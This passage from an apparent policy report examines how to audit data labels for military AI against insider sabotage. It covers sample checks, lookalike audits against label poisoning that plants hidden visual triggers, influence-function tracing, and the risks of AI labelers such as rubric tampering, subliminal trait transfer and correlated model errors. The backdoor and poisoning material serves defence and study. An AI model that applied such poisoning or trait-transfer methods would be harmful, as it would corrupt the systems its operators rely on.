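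The final report, *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), describes a milder procedure. Experts from the California Air National Guard, NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency checked a sample of the labels, found that 2–3% were wrong, and corrected those themselves. About 411,000 buildings in the data set have a damage rating. If the experts checked 4% of these ratings and the rest had the same error rate, about 8,000 to 12,000 wrong ratings remain.

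A sample this large measures the error rate well, but it can easily miss a small number of bad labels. If it covers a share s of the labels, the probability that it includes at least one of k bad ones is

1 − (1 − s)^k

The third column of the table assumes that the expert recognizes only half of the bad labels in the sample.

| Bad labels in the data set | Chance that a 4% sample includes at least one | Chance that the expert also recognizes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
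|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 34% | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 87% | 64% | 6% |
| 250 | Over 99% | 99% | 1.2% |

Auditors may realistically recognize half of the labeling errors in blurry images, since student reviewers in the building-damage study by Manzini and colleagues removed less than half of the disagreement with the committee.

An expert can also recognize an error without suspecting sabotage. If someone had deliberately mislabeled 250 of xBD's buildings, a 4% sample would contain about 10 of them, along with 300 to 500 ordinary mistakes. The expert would correct all of these labels and have no particular reason to investigate the 10 deliberate errors.

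The formula assumes that the experts sample labels one at a time, but xBD's experts sampled whole tasks. If 50 bad labels are all in one task, the chance that the experts check any of them falls from 87% to 4%.

An audit would do better to sample each labeler's work in every important class. If 5% of a person's labels in a class are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. For 40 labelers and five important classes, this takes 12,000 checks, fewer than the roughly 16,000 in a 4% sample of xBD's ratings.

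### Comparing an image with its lookalikes

Software can check every label instead of a sample. Dey and Islam (2026) tested this in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* on CIFAR-10, the set of small everyday images that Jha and colleagues used in their label-only experiment. In Dey and Islam's test, 3% of the labels were wrong, and a faint visual signal made the trained network classify nearly all images of one class, such as dogs, as another, such as cats.

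One audit compares each image's label with the labels of similar images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar images get similar lists. The software then finds the 20 images most similar to the one it is checking and counts how many have a different label. If an image is labeled "cat" and 17 of those 20 images are labeled "dog", its suspicion score is 17/20, or 0.85.

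Dey and Islam evaluated such scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect audit gives 1. For dogs labeled as cats, the audit scored 0.546 with features from the network trained on the suspect labels and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without those labels.

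The difference arises because a network trained on bad labels learns to fit them. If certain dogs are labeled as cats, the network changes its features until those dogs look like cats, and the wrong label then matches the labels of similar images. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of network on correct labels, and the audit scored 0.995, so the bad labels caused the problem, not the type of network. An auditor should therefore get the features from a model that has never been trained on the contractor's labels.

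A high score doesn't guarantee a safe model. The researchers also ran a second audit, which compares each image with the average of each class. They then deleted the most suspicious images and retrained the network. Where the wrong labels had taught the network to classify trucks with the hidden signal as deer, the signal's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2%. For the three other pairs of classes (dogs as cats, cats as dogs, and cars as trucks), it fell from between 94% and 99% to about 24%. Some of that remainder is ordinary confusion, because a network trained on correct labels still classifies about 6% of the dogs with the signal as cats.

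Military vehicles resemble each other more than trucks resemble deer, so the partial success is probably the better guide for a military data set.

Dey and Islam also ran Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors. For dogs labeled as cats, its AUROC was slightly higher than that of their own audit, 0.959 against 0.951. But when the same number of images were deleted using each method and the model was retrained, the hidden signal still worked 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with their audit. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, but only about the top 5% are deleted. A military customer choosing between audit tools should ask how the retrained model behaves as well as how accurately each tool detects bad labels.

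The audit takes little computing time, since running DINOv2 over the images took about 8% as long as training the network once. But DINOv2 may be much worse at finding lookalikes among satellite images, which Dey and Islam did not test, because it learned from web images much like those in CIFAR-10.

The rule for deleting images would also need to change for rare classes. The lookalike audit deletes an image if more than half of its 20 lookalikes have a different label. If a data set has only eight images of a missile launcher, each has at most seven other launchers among its lookalikes, so at least 13 of the 20 have a different label. The audit would delete all eight, even if every label were correct. Sending suspicious images to an expert instead of deleting them avoids this.

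This kind of audit also cannot find unlabeled objects, the most common error that Penquitt and colleagues found, because there is no label to compare.

### What does preference data reward?

Preference data is harder to audit because similar requests can have different good answers. The usual test of a reward model measures how often it predicts which answer people prefer, which reveals little about bad labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped 10% of the labels at random, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. More sensitive statistical tests detected the swap, but they require either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers usually have neither.

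Large errors can go unnoticed too. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the data set's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Wu's experiment with 50 people suggests that asking labelers about their past choices is a poor way to audit labels. The participants compared pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice, but in 200 cases the screen showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of these cases, and many defended the rejected answer. A labeler's later explanation is therefore weak evidence that the recorded choice is the one they made.

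A better approach is to look for patterns in the whole data set. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early tool that summarizes preference data as a list of readable principles, which people can then inspect for bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, take a more statistical approach, in three steps:

1. Software turns both answers in each pair into lists of numbers and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features that describe these differences, of which about four apply to any one pair.
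2. A language model reads examples of each feature and describes it in words, such as "refuses user's request".
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven data sets. In data from LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because people preferred an unsafe answer. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels that showed this preference most strongly, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its other abilities did not measurably change.

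The small correction produced a large improvement, but somebody had to decide that the votes against refusals were wrong. An audit can show which behavior the data rewards, but the customer has to decide whether it wants that behavior. The Pentagon wants fewer refusals, so it might look at the same finding and leave the labels alone.

The descriptions are also easy to misread. In another data set, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, apparently because sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The labelers did not seem to dislike it, as most of them leaned to the political center or left.

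Movva and colleagues' method also uses only the answers, not the requests. They found that adding the requests didn't improve predictions, perhaps because an answer often implies the question. Leaving out the requests could matter more in military data, where advising force may be right during an ambush but wrong at a checkpoint. A 32-feature summary would probably miss a behavior that appears in only a few hundred pairs.

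In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found 32 safety-related features inside a reward model and used them to score about 102,000 preference pairs. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% and retraining raised a 3-billion-parameter model's safety score from 94.86 to 96.46, while removing 4% at random lowered it slightly. Removing more than 4% did not help further.

SAFER has a weakness like the one Dey and Islam found in image audits. It counts a safety feature as good if the feature is stronger in the answers that labelers chose. If most labelers wrongly favored force, SAFER could count force as good and give the lowest scores to pairs from the few labelers who chose caution. Removing those pairs would make the bias worse.

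### Tracing a bias to particular labels

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training label counted slightly more or less, without retraining it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use them to find labels that make a reward model worse on a small set of trusted comparisons. The influence of label i is

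−(g_trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i measures how the model's error on label i changes as the model's parameters change, and g_trusted measures the same for the error on the trusted set. H measures how sharply the training error curves, which determines how far one label can move the model. A positive result means that giving the label more weight would increase the error on the trusted set, so the label is suspect.

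The checkpoint example shows the idea with a single number, the reward gap in favor of caution. Ten labelers each judge 100 comparisons. Nine choose caution 60% of the time, and the tenth always chooses force. That makes 540 votes for caution and 460 for force, so the gap is ln(540/460), or 0.16. Each vote for force lowers the gap by about 1/460, so the tenth labeler's 100 votes lower it by about 0.22. Removing those votes leaves 540 against 360 and raises the gap to 0.41, a change of 0.25. The estimate is close to the actual change and requires no retraining.

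Real reward models have billions of parameters, so Min and colleagues compress the calculation. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took about 11 hours, and computing the influence scores took another minute and a half.

One audit method was tested on 15,000 comparisons after some labels were reversed to favor long or flattering answers. It detected the reversals favoring length with an AUROC of 0.80 and those favoring flattery with 0.711, while other methods that score each label reached about 0.6. When the method was applied to the original labels, reviewers judged 47 of the 100 it ranked most suspicious to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

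So the method makes an expert's time more than three times as productive. But 38 of the 100 flagged labels were correct and 15 were ties, so deleting everything it flags would throw away a lot of good data.

The trusted set has to be designed to detect a particular bias. To find a preference for long answers, the researchers collected good, short ones. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but the AUROC fell to 0.620 when the trusted set came from a different data set. An agency worried about biased labels on the use of force would therefore need its own trusted comparisons on that subject, and whoever wrote them would decide what counts as a bias.

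Adding up the influence of everything one person labeled would give an estimate of that person's effect on the model. Min and colleagues did not try this with real labelers, but they used influence scores to bring a simulated non-expert's choices closer to those of a simulated expert with different priorities. Agreement between the two rose by 15.8%.

### Every label needs a history

An audit can trace its findings to individual labelers only if the data set records who made each label. Movva and colleagues could compare individual labelers in only some of their data, a data set called Community Alignment that identifies them. Most of its labelers preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs, a group that an average over the whole data set would have hidden.

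Each label's record needs at least a permanent ID for the labeler, the version of the labeling guidelines in force and the time the label was made. The ID can be a code, with names stored separately, so that an auditor can follow one person's work without learning who they are. The record should also keep the original label after a reviewer changes it. The software in Manzini and colleagues' study did not do this for drone images.

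The time and guideline version of each label matter because labelers change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", in which labels change over time, among the common errors in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. If a labeler chooses force 40% of the time until June and 60% afterward, the person may have changed, or a new guideline may have required everyone to reward decisive answers. If the guideline version is on record, an auditor can check whether colleagues' labels changed at the same time.

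Records can also show when labelers were unsure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends letting labelers answer "unsure" and tracking how often they do, because a forced choice may not reflect a preference. Many "unsure" answers on one topic may point to unclear guidelines rather than a bad labeler.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu, 2026) records how each preference label was produced. A language model marks attributes of the request and the two answers, and fixed rules turn those attributes into a preference. Anyone can later recompute the label from the stored attributes and rules. Human labelers could likewise mark attributes, such as whether an answer advises using force before a driver has been identified. If the customer later changed the rules, software could update the old labels without anyone having to judge the answers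 again.

Lyu points out that a reproducible label can still be wrong. If someone marks the wrong attribute, the rules will produce the same wrong label every time. Lyu's experiment was also small, with 465 preference pairs.

### Retraining without one labeler

Once a developer knows who made each label, it can measure a labeler's effect directly by retraining the model without that person's labels. In the checkpoint example, removing the labels of any one of the nine ordinary labelers lowers the gap from 0.16 to about 0.13, but removing the tenth labeler's raises it to 0.41, so the tenth stands out.

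Real results are noisier, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. In Dey and Islam's experiments, the success of the hidden signal after an audit typically varied by 2 or 3 points between training runs for the three difficult pairs. If a developer trains three copies for each comparison, testing 40 labelers takes 120 training runs, plus three with all the data. Testing two vendors takes only six, plus the same three, so it makes sense to start with vendors and use influence scores to choose which individuals to test.

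The developer should also remove the labels of whole groups, such as everyone who worked under one version of the guidelines. If two labelers share a bias, removing only one labeler's labels leaves the other's in place, so both labelers may look harmless.

Even a clear audit result doesn't show whether the tenth labeler is a saboteur or sincerely favors force. The audit also covers only the behavior the developer measures, so it can miss a model's hidden response to a rare phrase.

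### Who audits the contractor?

An annotation contractor has a conflict of interest in auditing its own labels, because finding errors costs it money and may lose it the contract. xBD is a better example to follow, because the experts who checked its labels included people from government disaster-response agencies, who know what damaged buildings look like.

A military customer that receives boxes and class names without labeler codes can check a random sample for mistakes, but it can't tell who made them. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor its contractors' systems, many of which are proprietary. They also write that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems. Their concern is with military AI in general,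 but it applies to labels too.

The contract should therefore give the customer the labeler codes, the original answers, and every version of the guidelines. It should also let the customer choose the sample, because the contractor has a reason to pick its cleanest batches. These rights have to cover subcontractors as well, or the customer will get only the prime contractor's records.

Contractors may reasonably object that such records reveal how they staff and price their work, but an independent auditor could examine the records and report only the results. The auditor would need a clearance for classified images and would become another insider. Letting the auditor read the labels but not change them would limit that risk.

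Commercial language models are harder to audit because the Pentagon buys them after training. It can't calculate influence scores or retrain with a vendor's labels removed unless the developer shares the preference data and the means to train on it. Developers are unlikely to share either. The Pentagon could more realistically demand that the developer retrain its reward model with each vendor's labels left out in turn, run tests the Pentagon chooses, and hand over the results.

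## Does labeling by AI remove the insider risk or move it?

AI labeling reduces the number of people who can tamper with individual labels, but it gives far more influence to whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions. Using several models doesn't fully solve this, because different models often make the same mistakes.

### How much labeling do models do?

Some detectors can now find objects from a short text description, such as "truck", without new training. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on four collections of everyday photographs and street scenes. Labeling the training images took 1.3 hours on one graphics processor and cost $1.18. The paper estimates that a cheap annotation service would have charged about $124,000 for the 3.4 million objects that people had marked in the same images.

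The AI labels were much worse when there were many classes. The best F1 score against human labels was 0.785 for a collection with 20 classes, but only 0.215 for one with 1,203, many of them rare. None of the collections contains overhead imagery, where a missile launcher would also be a rare class.

Other projects combine people and models. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta labeled data for the model of that name, which outlines objects. One model proposed a phrase such as "striped cat" and another drew the outlines. People first accepted or rejected these outlines, and Meta then used their verdicts to train AI verifiers. The verifiers roughly doubled the rate of labeling and left the hard cases to people. The finished data includes 52 million outlines from this mixed process and 1.4 billion that models made alone, so people had a part in at most 4% of the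 outlines. In new kinds of images, the AI verifiers could judge an outline without further training, but they needed more human labels to learn to notice missing objects.

Developers of language models have three main substitutes for human rankings:

- With AI feedback, a model reads a request, two answers and a list of written principles, and picks the better answer.
- With a scoring rubric, a model checks an answer against separate criteria and adds up the points.
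- With an automatically checkable reward, ordinary software tests the answer, for example by running a piece of code. This works for converting map coordinates, but no program can check whether guards at a checkpoint should have used force.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call one model checking another "a default instrument of AI oversight" and list supplying rewards among its uses. There seems to be no public figure for the share of human data in the leading models. Lambert judges that models now write most instruction data but that laboratories still highly value human preferences, which is about as specific as public accounts get.

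Military customers want more automation too. In July 2026 Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team for the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, said that companies could help the service use AI to tag its data in categories such as medical, air power and planning. Host's *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors* (2026), which reports his remarks, describes tagging as a way to organize incoming data and does not say whether the tags would train models. The president of Seekr, which supplies AI agents to the main Sequoia contractor, was more explicit, promising "high levels of automation across annotation and model building" (quoted in Edwards).

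### Why AI labeling could reduce the risk

Labeling with a model avoids the risks that come from a labeler's debts, foreign relatives or resentment of the customer. Even for a million images, there are no gig workers to vet or shared accounts to worry about. A model's labels are also easier to reproduce than a person's. If the contractor records the model version, prompt and settings, an auditor can run the same model on the same images and compare the labels.

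The strongest argument is probably cost. Labeling 100,000 boxes a second time would cost about $3,600 at the annotation service's price and about 3 cents at Griffin and colleagues' computing price. At the lower price, double labeling would be affordable for every item, at least for the classes that models recognize well.

### Who controls the model and the prompt?

One of 40 human labelers supplies 2.5% of the labels, but the person who writes an AI labeler's prompt influences all of them.

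A single change to a rubric can reverse preferences throughout a data set. In the checkpoint example, suppose the rubric gives the cautious answer 3 points for avoiding unnecessary force, and gives the forceful answer 1 point for being clear and 1 for being quick. The cautious answer wins by 3 to 2. If someone lowers the points for avoiding unnecessary force from 3 to 1, the forceful answer wins by 2 to 1, and so do similar answers in the rest of the data. By comparison, reversing a 60–40 preference among 40 human labelers took seven people who always chose force. A model that applies the rubric consistently also hides disagreement, because it records a unanimous preference where people would have split.

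The people who train an AI labeler have a similar influence. SAM 3's first AI verifiers learned from human verdicts on 4.3 million image-phrase pairs, and the next phase added 122 million pairs. A bias in those human verdicts could therefore have spread to a data set 28 times as large.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusions researchers draw from AI-made labels. The paper uses "hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion through that choice, whether by accident or on purpose.

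One study used 37 labeling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen AI models produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and with AI labels, and counted the AI-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one.

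The conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time for the best models and half the time for small ones. Someone free to pick among the tested models and prompts could do much more damage:

| Deliberate aim | Share of hypotheses where at least one combination achieved it |
|---|---|
| Show an effect where there was none | 94.4% |
| Hide a real effect | 98.1% |
| Reverse a real effect | 68.3% |

The wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in accidental errors, and no style of prompt was reliably better than another. This is compatible with the table, because a person who wants a particular answer needs only one of the 90 combinations of 18 models and five prompts to produce it. If each combination independently had a 5% chance of producing that answer, the chance that at least one would is 99%.

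The 31% figure doesn't mean that 31% of the labels were wrong or that 31% of models trained on them would misbehave. A few labels can push a result past the threshold for statistical significance, whereas training usually averages over many labels. The closest military parallel is a case near a threshold, such as the armed-figure example, where two extra "armed" labels in 200 changed whether the system raised an alert.

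Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. A military customer could require both and apply two-person control to any later change. They also found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and AI labels without a statistical correction. Such a small sample misses many real effects, but the finding suggests that a small set of human labels is worth keeping separate.

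Automation also removes people who might question a bad rule, such as one that labels ambulances as trucks. A model will usually follow the rule unless someone has asked it to report doubtful ones.

### Can a model pass on a trait through unrelated data?

An AI labeler might also influence a model through labels that all look correct. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it on other models. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete replies that contain anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats far more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

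Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student shared a base model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters are those of the base model plus a small change Δ, which makes it love cats. Let g record how one output, such as the probability that the next number is 412, responds to each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about g·Δ. A student that starts from the same base model and takes a small training step toward the teacher's output changes its own parameters by about

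η(g·Δ)g

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and Δ is η(g·Δ)², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student toward the teacher in other respects too. A student with different starting parameters has a different g, so nothing guarantees the overlap.

Later work raises doubts about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that with LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model, the effect depended on the size of the add-on. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on context. One student model's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with its usual opening instructions, but only to 12.9% without them.

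*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect when training all the parameters of a small model. It also found that a shared base model is not necessary, though it makes a large difference. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students favored the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, this happened for 19% of students, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

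A contractor can reduce this risk fairly easily by choosing an AI labeler from a different family than the model being trained. It is unclear how large the risk is for military labels. These experiments tested preferences for things like animals and trees, not caution or force, and the teacher models passed them on through long lists of numbers or detailed probabilities, which carry much more information than a choice between two answers.

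### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second AI labeler is useful only if it is often right when the first is wrong. Otherwise, both can fail for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, a second labeler may therefore catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes.

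Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this is 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. On a separate test in which they chose the better of two AI answers, the nine were worth 2.0 votes.

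Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kind of question. This comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor, because the majority view of 100 human annotators defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would not count as one.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 models and measured how often both accepted the same false claim. If the two are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong at a rate of

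p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The models' judgments were read from internal activity as well as written answers. With one method of reading internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The table applies the formula to a first labeler who is wrong 10% of the time. The correlations come from the first method, and the error rates are illustrative.

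| Second labeler | Its error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Different family | 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |

For unintentional errors, a less accurate model from another family can therefore be a worse partner than an accurate one from the same family. A different family is still the safer choice against a hidden behavior or an inherited trait.

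Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no trusted answers. It presents both models with a claim and its opposite, such as "this vehicle is larger than that one" and "this vehicle is smaller than that one". If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The check misses the error when both models consistently choose the wrong side, as they probably would if they shared a misconception about a vehicle.

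### Do reviewers correct the model or follow it?

Human review of AI labels is the obvious safeguard, and it works best on simple errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required applying the written rules. People who liked AI missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Everyone saw a suggested answer, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors people would have made without one.

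*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions with a group that did not. The 410 annotators assigned themes to quotations from community conversations, many of them about COVID-19 vaccination. Without suggestions, the labels chosen by at least three of five annotators overlapped with GPT-4's labels 40% of the time. When annotators saw the suggestions first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. The suggestions did not save time.

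Some annotators may have changed their minds for good reasons, since the themes were open to interpretation, but their agreement was no longer independent evidence. Two labelers who see the same suggestion can both repeat the model's mistake, so redundant labeling can produce high inter-annotator agreement on a wrong label. The test labels have the same problem. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels people chose alone and 0.79 against labels they chose after seeing its suggestions.

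Seekr's agents will support both labeling and quality checks at Enabled Intelligence, so the same underlying model could give an analyst both a wrong label and a mistaken approval of it. The companies have not said whether the two tasks will use different models, or whether analysts will label anything before they see the agents' suggestions.

### What if the human labeler is using a chatbot?

A customer who pays for human labels may be getting AI labels without knowing it. In mid-2025 Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a short survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants as likely chatbot users, mainly because of pasted text, but could not confirm individual cases. They also cite an earlier estimate that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers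 used a language model to summarize texts, a task closer to writing instruction data than answering a survey is.

Researchers often don't notice when crowd workers submit AI-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds reported seeing AI-written ones, and the share was higher among those with more experience. Gold-standard items, which are test questions with known answers, may not catch these answers, since a chatbot can pass many of them.

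Suppose a person and an AI labeler each get 10% of items wrong when sorting them into two classes. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of items. If the person secretly copies a third of their labels from that AI labeler, both are wrong on 4%.

The measurements come from surveys and summaries, and a chatbot is less convenient for drawing bounding boxes than for writing answers. A secure facility would keep out public chatbots, but classified networks now have their own language models, so contractors would still need a rule about when labelers may use them.

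When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk to block chatbots, chatbot use fell but the quality of the answers got worse. On Prolific, they flagged no chatbot use in a group they had simply asked not to use AI.

### Which pairing is most independent?

The most promising arrangement is probably to have a person and a model label the same item separately, with a second person settling disagreements. The first person should see no suggested labels and have no access to a chatbot. The labeling model should be accurate and come from a different family than the model being trained. Whoever writes the labeling model's prompt should not also label items or settle disagreements, because that person could otherwise control both answers.

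The prompt should not simply copy the labeling guidelines, because the model would then follow any bad rule in them. Someone who did not write the guidelines could instead write the prompt from a description of what the system is for.

For preference data, this pairing would mainly be useful for finding topics, such as the use of force, where the model's choices differ from people's, so the customer can decide what it wants.

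The case for pairing a person with a model is inferred from separate studies. Kohli lists mixed panels of people and models as an open question, and there seems to be no public measurement of how often trained analysts and models make the same mistakes on military imagery. Camouflaged vehicles may fool both, which would weaken the case for pairing them. It is also unknown whether professional analysts defer to suggestions as much as crowd workers do.

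An agency could measure shared labeling errors during a field exercise, when it knows where every vehicle is. Some analysts would label the images alone, others would label them with a model's suggestions, and several models would label them separately. The agency could then count the shared errors for each pairing and each class of vehicle, including the launchers that everyone missed.
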